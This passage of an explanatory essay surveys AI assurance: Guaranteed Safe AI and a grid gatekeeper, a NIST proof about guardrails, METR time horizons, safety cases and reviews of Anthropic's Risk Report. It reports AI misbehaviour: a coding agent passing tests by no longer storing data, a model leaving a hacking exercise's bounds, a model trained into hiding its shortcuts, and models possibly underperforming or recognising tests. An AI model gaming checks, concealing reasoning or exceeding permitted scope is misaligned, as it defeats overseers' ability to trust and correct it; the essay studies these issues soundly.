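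Checking a model's products is enough when people use only what has passed the check and someone has reviewed the specification. A company could install AI-written encryption code on that basis without trusting the model that wrote it. The method is much harder to apply to the person in Bean and colleagues' experiment who needed to know whether to go to hospital, because nobody can state the right answer as a theorem about their symptoms. Lorica describes a case in between, in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. Requiring a proof that stored data can always be read back would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to require it.

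If a system acts in the physical world, the statement to be proved must also describe the surroundings its actions affect. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set out to make such descriptions possible.

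## Guaranteed Safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Unlike a proof about a compression program, which can ignore almost everything outside the computer, a proof that an AI system will not black out a city has to cover power stations, the weather and people's electricity use. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a general method for producing such proofs. The 17 researchers include Russell and Tegmark, who helped write the 2015 priorities; Seshia, who set out five challenges for verified AI; and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

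"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system when a failure would be disastrous. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Guaranteed Safe AI has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that, if the world model is right, the system will meet the specification, or will break it with no more than a stated probability.

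By the paper's definition, a system is guaranteed safe if the verifier supplies such a guarantee, the specification reflects how much risk society accepts, and the world model covers every future effect that the specification concerns. A system can therefore be "guaranteed safe" even if harm is still possible.

The structure resembles the 2015 theorem, in which a system meets requirements ψ if its environment satisfies assumptions φ. Here φ becomes a model that engineers build, audit and correct in its own right. The model also has to represent ignorance. For example, engineers may know from records that the wind drops sharply on 5% of afternoons, but have no basis for giving odds on how households will respond to a new tariff. The model should then allow a range of household responses without assigning them probabilities.

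Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' own | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
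| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few easily defined properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules in which neural networks define some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None, because the property holds in every possible world | AI-written rules whose parts people have all audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
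| 6 | | Comprehensive hand-written rules | Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Each column has its own scale. The researchers think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, whereas automated attacks on a chatbot reach only level 4 or 5. The spam filter's address-book rule needs no world model, since it holds whatever happens outside the computer. But without a world model, a proof can cover only a program's outputs, not their effects.

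### A gatekeeper for an electricity grid

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to put these ideas into practice. In the programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) suggests balancing electricity grids as an early use. Operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment, which gets harder as they add wind power and batteries. An AI might do this more cheaply, but operators would not want to find its mistakes by trial and error.

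The thesis calls its safeguard a *gatekeeper*. In one version, a verifier checks each action before the AI takes it. The verifier has to show that a simple backup controller, which must be safe but need not be efficient, could still return the grid to a safe state after the action.

As an invented example, suppose a region has 150 megawatts of fast reserve, in batteries and gas plants, and the AI makes a decision every five minutes. According to the world model, there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that changes in demand and wind will use up more than 100 megawatts before the next decision. The backup controller can handle any change up to the size of the reserve, and it then brings in slower power stations to refill the reserve.

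The AI proposes to sell 30 megawatts of the reserve to a neighbouring region. That would leave 120, more than 100, so the gatekeeper allows the sale. Five minutes later, with demand unchanged, the AI proposes to sell another 40 megawatts. That would leave 80, so the verifier cannot certify the sale, and the gatekeeper blocks it and hands control to the backup. The handover is safe because the verifier showed five minutes earlier that the backup could cope from this position. The gatekeeper does the same if the verifier runs out of time.

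This is a proof by induction. If the grid starts in a recoverable state and every permitted action leaves it in one, it stays recoverable, apart from the small chance of failure allowed at each step. The verifier checks the proposed sale, not the network that proposed it, so the operator could use an AI that nobody understands, or even one trying to cause a blackout. The protection covers only what the specification mentions, so this gatekeeper would not block a sale of electricity at a terrible price.

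### What the guarantee is worth

A probability of failure means little unless we know what period it covers. A system that makes a decision every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of leading to a blackout, the chance of at least one blackout in a year is about 10%.

Suppose the engineers do much better, and prove that harm has a probability of at most 0.000001 over a whole year if the world model is right. Suppose also that the model has a 0.01 probability of being wrong, and that anything could happen if it is. The bound in the real world is then

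0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

This bound is about 10,000 times weaker than the figure in the proof. Halving the chance that the model is wrong would halve the bound, while making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it.

The 0.01 is an upper limit and not a forecast, because a model can be wrong without anyone coming to harm. Like Seshia and colleagues with their car, Dalrymple and colleagues want a *runtime monitor* that switches to the backup when the model's assumptions fail. If this prevents harm in 99% of the cases where the model is wrong, the bound falls to about

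0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001.

The monitor then improves the bound a hundredfold. But the 99% figure also needs evidence, and the backup may fail for the same reason as the model. For example, a hard frost that nobody included in the model could raise demand and also stop the gas plants the backup relies on.

Engineers cannot prove the 0.01 figure either. To support it from observation with 95% confidence, they would need 299 comparable models that had each gone a year without a serious error. They are unlikely to have that many, so the figure will rest largely on judgement.

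Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation for a system that acts repeatedly. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe relative to the model will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For that bound to be 99% over a year of decisions made every five minutes, ε can be no more than about one in ten million.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

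Andrew Dickson argues that world models will not be good enough for the threats that matter most. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 researchers, quotes and answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of Dickson's examples is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the program would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed, because a defective transistor could still have caused a failure. Dickson also doubts that anyone can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

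Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be true even if nobody can say what the temperature will be. She wants world models that are *sound overapproximations*, meaning that they allow for everything that can happen and perhaps for some things that can't. The grid engineers do not need to measure every kettle if they have a reliable upper bound on how fast demand can rise. A guarantee that covers only a short period can also be enough when a backup is ready, because it has to last only until the verifier has checked the next few steps.

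This is a good answer for a well-understood system such as a grid, but the engineers can be too cautious. If they allowed for swings of 400 megawatts, a reserve of 150 would never be enough, and the gatekeeper would reject everything the AI proposed. They need a range wide enough to include the swings that really happen and narrow enough to let the AI do something useful. Ammann's example suggests how hard that is even for a small physical system. To train a robot to play table tennis, Google DeepMind's researchers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat by adding three springs to their simulation. The robot could beat most people, but nobody had proven a limit on the approximation's error.

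A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible, and argued that a guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The second objection is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring is needed in case it is wrong. Whether useful sound approximations are feasible has to be assessed for each system.

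Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI could do great damage with one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every harmful thing it might do. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down where other people can challenge them.

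Even rare errors in a model can matter a lot, because an AI that searches for the best option may choose one that the model wrongly rates as good. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that discovers a rarely used shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never seen the forklift trucks that drive there. Suppose the model is wrong about only this route out of 100. If the shortcut looks fastest, the robot will take it on every trip. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has better data. He also finds that current methods for guaranteeing safety during learning need an accurate model in advance, need complete knowledge of how the surroundings behave, or do not scale to large problems.

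Living things are much harder to model than warehouses. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would verify, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likened this to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The number is rhetorical, and AI may well speed up that progress. But biologists who use AlphaFold still need experiments to determine how a drug fits into a single protein, which is a far smaller problem than predicting what a new virus would do to a human body.

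### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not define what counts as harm. Dalrymple's thesis gives a sample specification, which requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The comparison with inaction excludes harm that would have happened anyway, such as storm damage. But it would work badly for an electricity grid, where a blackout would soon follow if nobody balanced supply and demand. An AI that caused a blackout might therefore meet the specification, because inaction would have harmed the same people. The grid's existing controller would be a better baseline.

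The problem is worse for a chatbot because whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so a rule against harmful advice needs a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. They could also use a measure that is easier to apply and usually tracks harm, but by Goodhart's law, a system that optimises hard against it may satisfy it and still do harm.

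A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how to write a specification that forbids an AI from exploiting human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can account for a set of possible human behaviours without predicting which will occur. That works for pedestrians, because their speed is limited. But people can respond to a sentence in almost any way, so a gatekeeper that accounted for every possible response might have to block nearly all advice.

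Narrower specifications are easier to write. The same researchers suggest a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a way to recognise them, but no theory of harm. The list provides safety by limiting what the system can do, like the short list of creams in Utah's acne pilot. The machine could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list.

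Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can calculate that a larger reserve makes blackouts rarer and electricity more expensive, but they can't learn from that calculation whether a town would prefer fewer blackouts or cheaper electricity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, describes six teams from fields such as law, economics and philosophy working on how to align specifications with society's values. Amsterdam's welfare algorithm shows why this is difficult, since the people it affected objected to its purpose as well as its error rate.

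### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted AI models to help experts write world models and specifications, with people reviewing every change. Another AI would search for a proof that a controller met the specification, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone deployed the controller. By the end of the programme, he hoped to show this working in at least one area where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

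He also had a political aim. If the method worked, scientists around the world might agree that people should use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards. In his simplified model, rival developers could accept this if the restrictions made AI safe within 15 years and still allowed more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

When ARIA (2024) announced the first funding, its then chief executive, Ilan Gur, said that people will "only reap the benefits" of AI if its outputs "can be verified and relied upon". Crystallographers can verify AlphaFold's predictions but can't rely on them, yet AlphaFold is still very useful.

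In November 2025 the programme changed direction. Close to the application deadline, ARIA dropped its plan to choose a team to adapt AI models for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected ordinary commercial development to soon supply many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. Anthropic's proofs about 123 software libraries have since supported his prediction for writing proofs, but not for modelling the physical world.

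The second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May 2026. Ammann, now programme director, says that £18 million meant for adapting AI models has gone to tools for modelling and proof instead. She also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One practical advantage is that a water company can install verified software without waiting for rival AI developers to reach an agreement.

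Much of the money for tools goes into helping many AI agents work on large proofs at once. The programme is particularly interested in *certificates*, which are hard to find but easy to check. A simple one for a grid could use the square of the gap between the actual frequency and the target. If a controller halves the gap every second, the square falls to a quarter of its previous value every second. A checker can confirm that the gap shrinks towards zero just by showing that the square always falls, without simulating every possible future. For a complicated grid, nobody may be able to write such a formula by hand, so an AI would search for one.

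Ammann argues that without trustworthy checks, society will "pay the cost twice", by suffering security failures it could have prevented and by missing out on useful AI that people don't trust enough to adopt. Different organisations may well suffer these losses at the same time, but for any single use, one tends to replace the other. A company that refuses to install unchecked AI code, for example, loses the benefit of the code but avoids the risk of an attack. Ammann does not estimate how much benefit people are losing. The spread of Epic's first sepsis model suggests that, in some fields at least, buyers trust AI too readily.

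Cybersecurity also suits formal methods, as an earlier American military programme, HACMS, showed. Attackers hired to break into its systems, including a piloted helicopter, could not defeat the formally verified components. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

Results are still preliminary. ARIA says one team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains, and is now working with companies on possible products. Ammann's thesis does not report any finished demonstration of a gatekeeper. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA still hopes to extend it to energy, transport and medical devices. The programme changed course because AI was progressing fast and the prospects for international agreement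 were poor, not because an attempt to model the physical world had failed. Dickson's main objection therefore remains untested, and will for a while longer because the programme is starting with software.

Ammann acknowledges two other difficulties. The plan assumes AI models will remain reasonably steerable, perhaps through 2030, because people will use them to help write specifications as well as proofs. A buyer also needs some reason to believe that a proof describes the machine they are buying and not a slightly different one.

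### What the NIST proof rules out

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails is "universally robust" against hostile prompts. NIST presents the proof as an extension of the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. If the result applied to every safeguard, it would also cast doubt on the grid's gatekeeper.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a chatbot whose policy forbids certain prompts, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one makes another. Vassilev's theorem is that for every proof checker, there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts that the checker can never confirm.

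The statement used in the proof has this form:

every program that outputs the prompt x is more than n bits long.

Only finitely many programs have up to n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Suppose that n is a million and that the checker can confirm the statement for some prompt. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts one. If the fixed part of the program takes 10,000 bits, recording n adds only about 20, so a program of about 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot confirm the statement for any prompt.

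The proof thus rules out a checker that can confirm every true statement about how long a program must be to produce a forbidden prompt. A guardrail instead decides whether to block a prompt, and it can block one without any information about the shortest program that would print it. The policy blocks every prompt used in the argument.

Vassilev nevertheless concludes that some hostile prompts will get past any policy. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, which would be useless but would let no hostile prompt through.

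Vassilev gives a second version for real chatbots, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so in principle someone could check them all, but in practice there are far too many. Even using only 26 letters and a space, the number of possible 1,000-character prompts has more than 1,400 digits.

Vassilev's practical conclusion is still sensible, but the evidence for it comes more from experience than from Gödel. People can express the same request in endless ways, including poems, role-play and pictures made of text characters. He cites a public competition in which such attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against those they find, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

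None of this rules out a guarantee for a restricted system. The grid's verifier has to check whether at least 100 megawatts would remain after a proposed sale, which is simple arithmetic. On a more complicated grid, the verifier may be unable to prove that some safe actions are safe. The gatekeeper rejects those actions, so the limits of proof cost the operator some money but do not make the grid less safe. If an attacker used a prompt to take over the AI, the gatekeeper would still check every sale the AI proposed.

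*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to reach a similarly sweeping conclusion. Under the theorem, no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property that concerns its behaviour. But people can still prove such a property for one particular program, as the seL4 team did for their microkernel. Engineers can choose a design they can prove things about. They have much less choice with a general-purpose agent, which may send any email or run any program, because the freedom that makes it useful also makes it hard to specify.

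## General-purpose AI agents and what developers can show about them

An AI *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing its next action. Because the correct behavior of a general-purpose agent is hard to specify, its developer has to offer weaker evidence than a proof. The developer usually starts by counting how often the agent finishes its tasks.

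### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance rises to about 90%. To have the same 90% chance on a 1,000-step task, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs one. Real agents repair many of their mistakes. When a program fails to run, for example, the agent can read the error message and try again. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time. Models that write formal proofs gain even more from retrying, because the checker catches almost every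 bad step.

An agent can't fix a mistake it doesn't notice. If it misreads a request at the start, it may carry out every later step correctly and still deliver the wrong thing. Asking it to review its own work may not help, since it could easily misread the request the same way again. Self-correction therefore helps most in work like programming, where mistakes tend to be visible.

### METR's time horizons

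METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, using a method it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

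Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete, so it doesn't mean that the agent works alone for 27 hours. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer, and the horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace an experienced employee for that long.

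An agent that succeeds "half the time" overall can still succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. METR examined the results of OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On tasks with mixed results, an agent needs constant checking, like the scheduling assistant that fails at random.

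The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. METR's curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that relays METR's results, GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. That makes β about 0.8, and the formula then gives the horizons for other success rates:

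| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon on METR's curve | Horizon if the risk of failure were the same every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | 2 minutes |

The 90% and 99% figures on METR's curve are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons also held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that model's 80% horizon would be about five hours.

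The last column repeats the compounding calculation with minutes in place of steps. On METR's curve, GPT-5 does worse on short tasks than this calculation predicts and better on long ones. Its failures may therefore depend more on the kind of task than on the number of steps, which would be consistent with its failing some tasks every time. But the shape of the curve is uncertain. METR (2026) found that, for recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Changes that large would reduce the ratio of GPT-5's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon from more than five to less than two.

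The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so 27 hours could become 12 or 62. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal proportional increases in horizon are not equally hard to achieve. AI systems find tasks that take people 2 minutes nearly as difficult as tasks that take 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

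### Agents at work

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can check, while real work is less self-contained and harder to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running finished models).

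In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters greatly overestimate what agents can do. He compares the companies' internal 80% horizons with a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

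That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7-hour figure was extrapolated from an index of other test scores, not measured by METR. Naam's critics also objected that some real tasks are impossible, which matters a great deal at high success rates. If 15% of requests of every length are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. A fair comparison would require the success rate of OpenAI's researchers on the same requests.

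Still, part of the gap is probably real. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. Automated tests can miss faults that would make an employer reject the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

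### Whether reliability has kept pace

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Kapoor, Narayanan and coauthors, 2026) sets out separate measures of reliability, covering whether an agent gives consistent results when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes, whether its failures are predictable and how much harm its errors do. The researchers tested 14 models and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

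METR's results look more encouraging, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. On METR's curve for GPT-5, the model fails 20% of the time at tasks that take a person 25 minutes. If the 50% horizon rose to 27 hours and the curve kept its shape, that failure rate would fall to about 3%. Agents have therefore probably become much more reliable at jobs they could already do in 2025.

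The two findings are compatible. People give agents longer tasks as the agents improve, so the failure rate they experience may hardly change. An agent can also solve more tasks overall and still give inconsistent results on those near the limit of its ability. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors tested models that predate the latest advances, so their results may understate how consistent current agents are.

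Success rates also don't measure what else an agent does while pursuing its goal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise in which Britain's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and it ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

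A scorer who recorded only whether the model retrieved the data could have counted some of those nine runs as successes. A tester could also have missed the behaviour by chance. If each run had an independent 21% chance of going out of bounds, a tester who did ten runs would have about a 10% chance of never seeing it happen.

### Training a model to hide its shortcuts

A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes but won't necessarily pursue the right goal, which was Paul Christiano's concern. Developers try to instil the right goals through training, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. The score is only a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for what the developer wants.

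Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

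Some invented scores show why. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and mentioning a shortcut costs 0.5:

| What the model does | Score |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and doesn't mention it | 1.0 |

Training on these scores favours the silent shortcut. This requires no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores best. If the penalty applied to every shortcut, mentioned or not, both kinds of shortcut would score 0.5 and the honest attempt would score highest. But the developer would then have to detect every shortcut, and a written admission is one of the easiest ways to detect one.

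The accident also made the model's reasoning less useful as evidence of its behaviour. Before training, a developer could have learned a good deal about that behaviour by reading the reasoning. Afterwards, a developer who counted only mentions would have concluded that the penalty was working. Google uses the run to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. This was one accidental run, not a controlled experiment, but it resembles a case described in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in which a model learned to conceal its plans to cheat on programming tests.

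### Whether alignment training carries over

Even a well-chosen score covers only the situations that come up in training. A deployed agent will face others, so its developer needs to know whether its good behaviour carries over to them. This is distribution shift applied to the agent's goals instead of its accuracy.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues report some encouraging evidence from experiments on older Claude models at Anthropic. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test that put the model itself in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

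When Kutasov and colleagues instead trained a model on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but its results on separate audits did not. This resembles the data leakage that misled researchers who predicted civil wars. An outsider can therefore learn little from a good score on an alignment test without knowing how closely the training cases resembled the test cases.

Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Anthropic, was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was summarising experience, not reporting a new experiment, but Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own training. Kutasov and colleagues showed that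 some methods can carry over to a very different test, but Lindsey's account suggests that developers can't yet count on this.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use *safety cases* to combine different kinds of evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The evidence could be failed attempts in testing. The argument would have to explain why the model would also fail outside the tests, including when a skilled person helps it.

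Safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification and can work through its possible failures in advance. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may also find that the model has changed without notice, so its safety evidence no longer describes the product its customers are using.

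Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. In one part, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. Two of its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely. It also claims that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment enough to prevent catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" a year earlier in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

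Anthropic supports the claim about hidden misalignment with several weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, the new models' training and tests of their behaviour. Such evidence is stronger in combination only if its weaknesses are independent. Suppose a misaligned model would pass each of two checks 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, it passes both 4% of the time. If both depend on the model not realising that it is being tested, it may pass both nearly 20% of the time, so the second check adds almost nothing. Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

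### METR's review

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

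Anthropic and METR therefore disagree more about the reasons than the rating. Anthropic argues that its models are probably well aligned and that safeguards would limit the damage if they were not. METR was more persuaded that the models could not yet do catastrophic damage. METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but made no redactions.

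Since then Anthropic has given METR more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore given a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions.

The first results show the limits of this arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions against the redacted evidence the way they can run the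 checker on Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Assurance as capabilities grow

Suppose, in a simplified example, that a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one and inclined to do so, and safeguards that fail to stop it. If the probabilities are 2%, 10% and 30%, each given the ones before, the overall risk is

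0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006.

If the model's successor has an 80% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.024, 40 times the original figure. To bring it back down, the developer would have to reduce the combined probability of misalignment and safeguard failure by a factor of 40, and show that it had done so. METR considered Anthropic's evidence weakest on misalignment and safeguards.

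An argument from limited capabilities is still useful because a developer can test it. If a model convincingly fails difficult tasks, that is useful evidence about the risk, whatever the model's goals are. But the failure has to be genuine, and a model might perform below its ability in a test. The argument also becomes outdated quickly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grew by about 85% between mid-July, the date of the models that METR reviewed, and 20 October, when METR published its review. A developer who relies on this argument has to repeat the tests several times a year, and must have better evidence of alignment or stronger safeguards ready before a model passes them.
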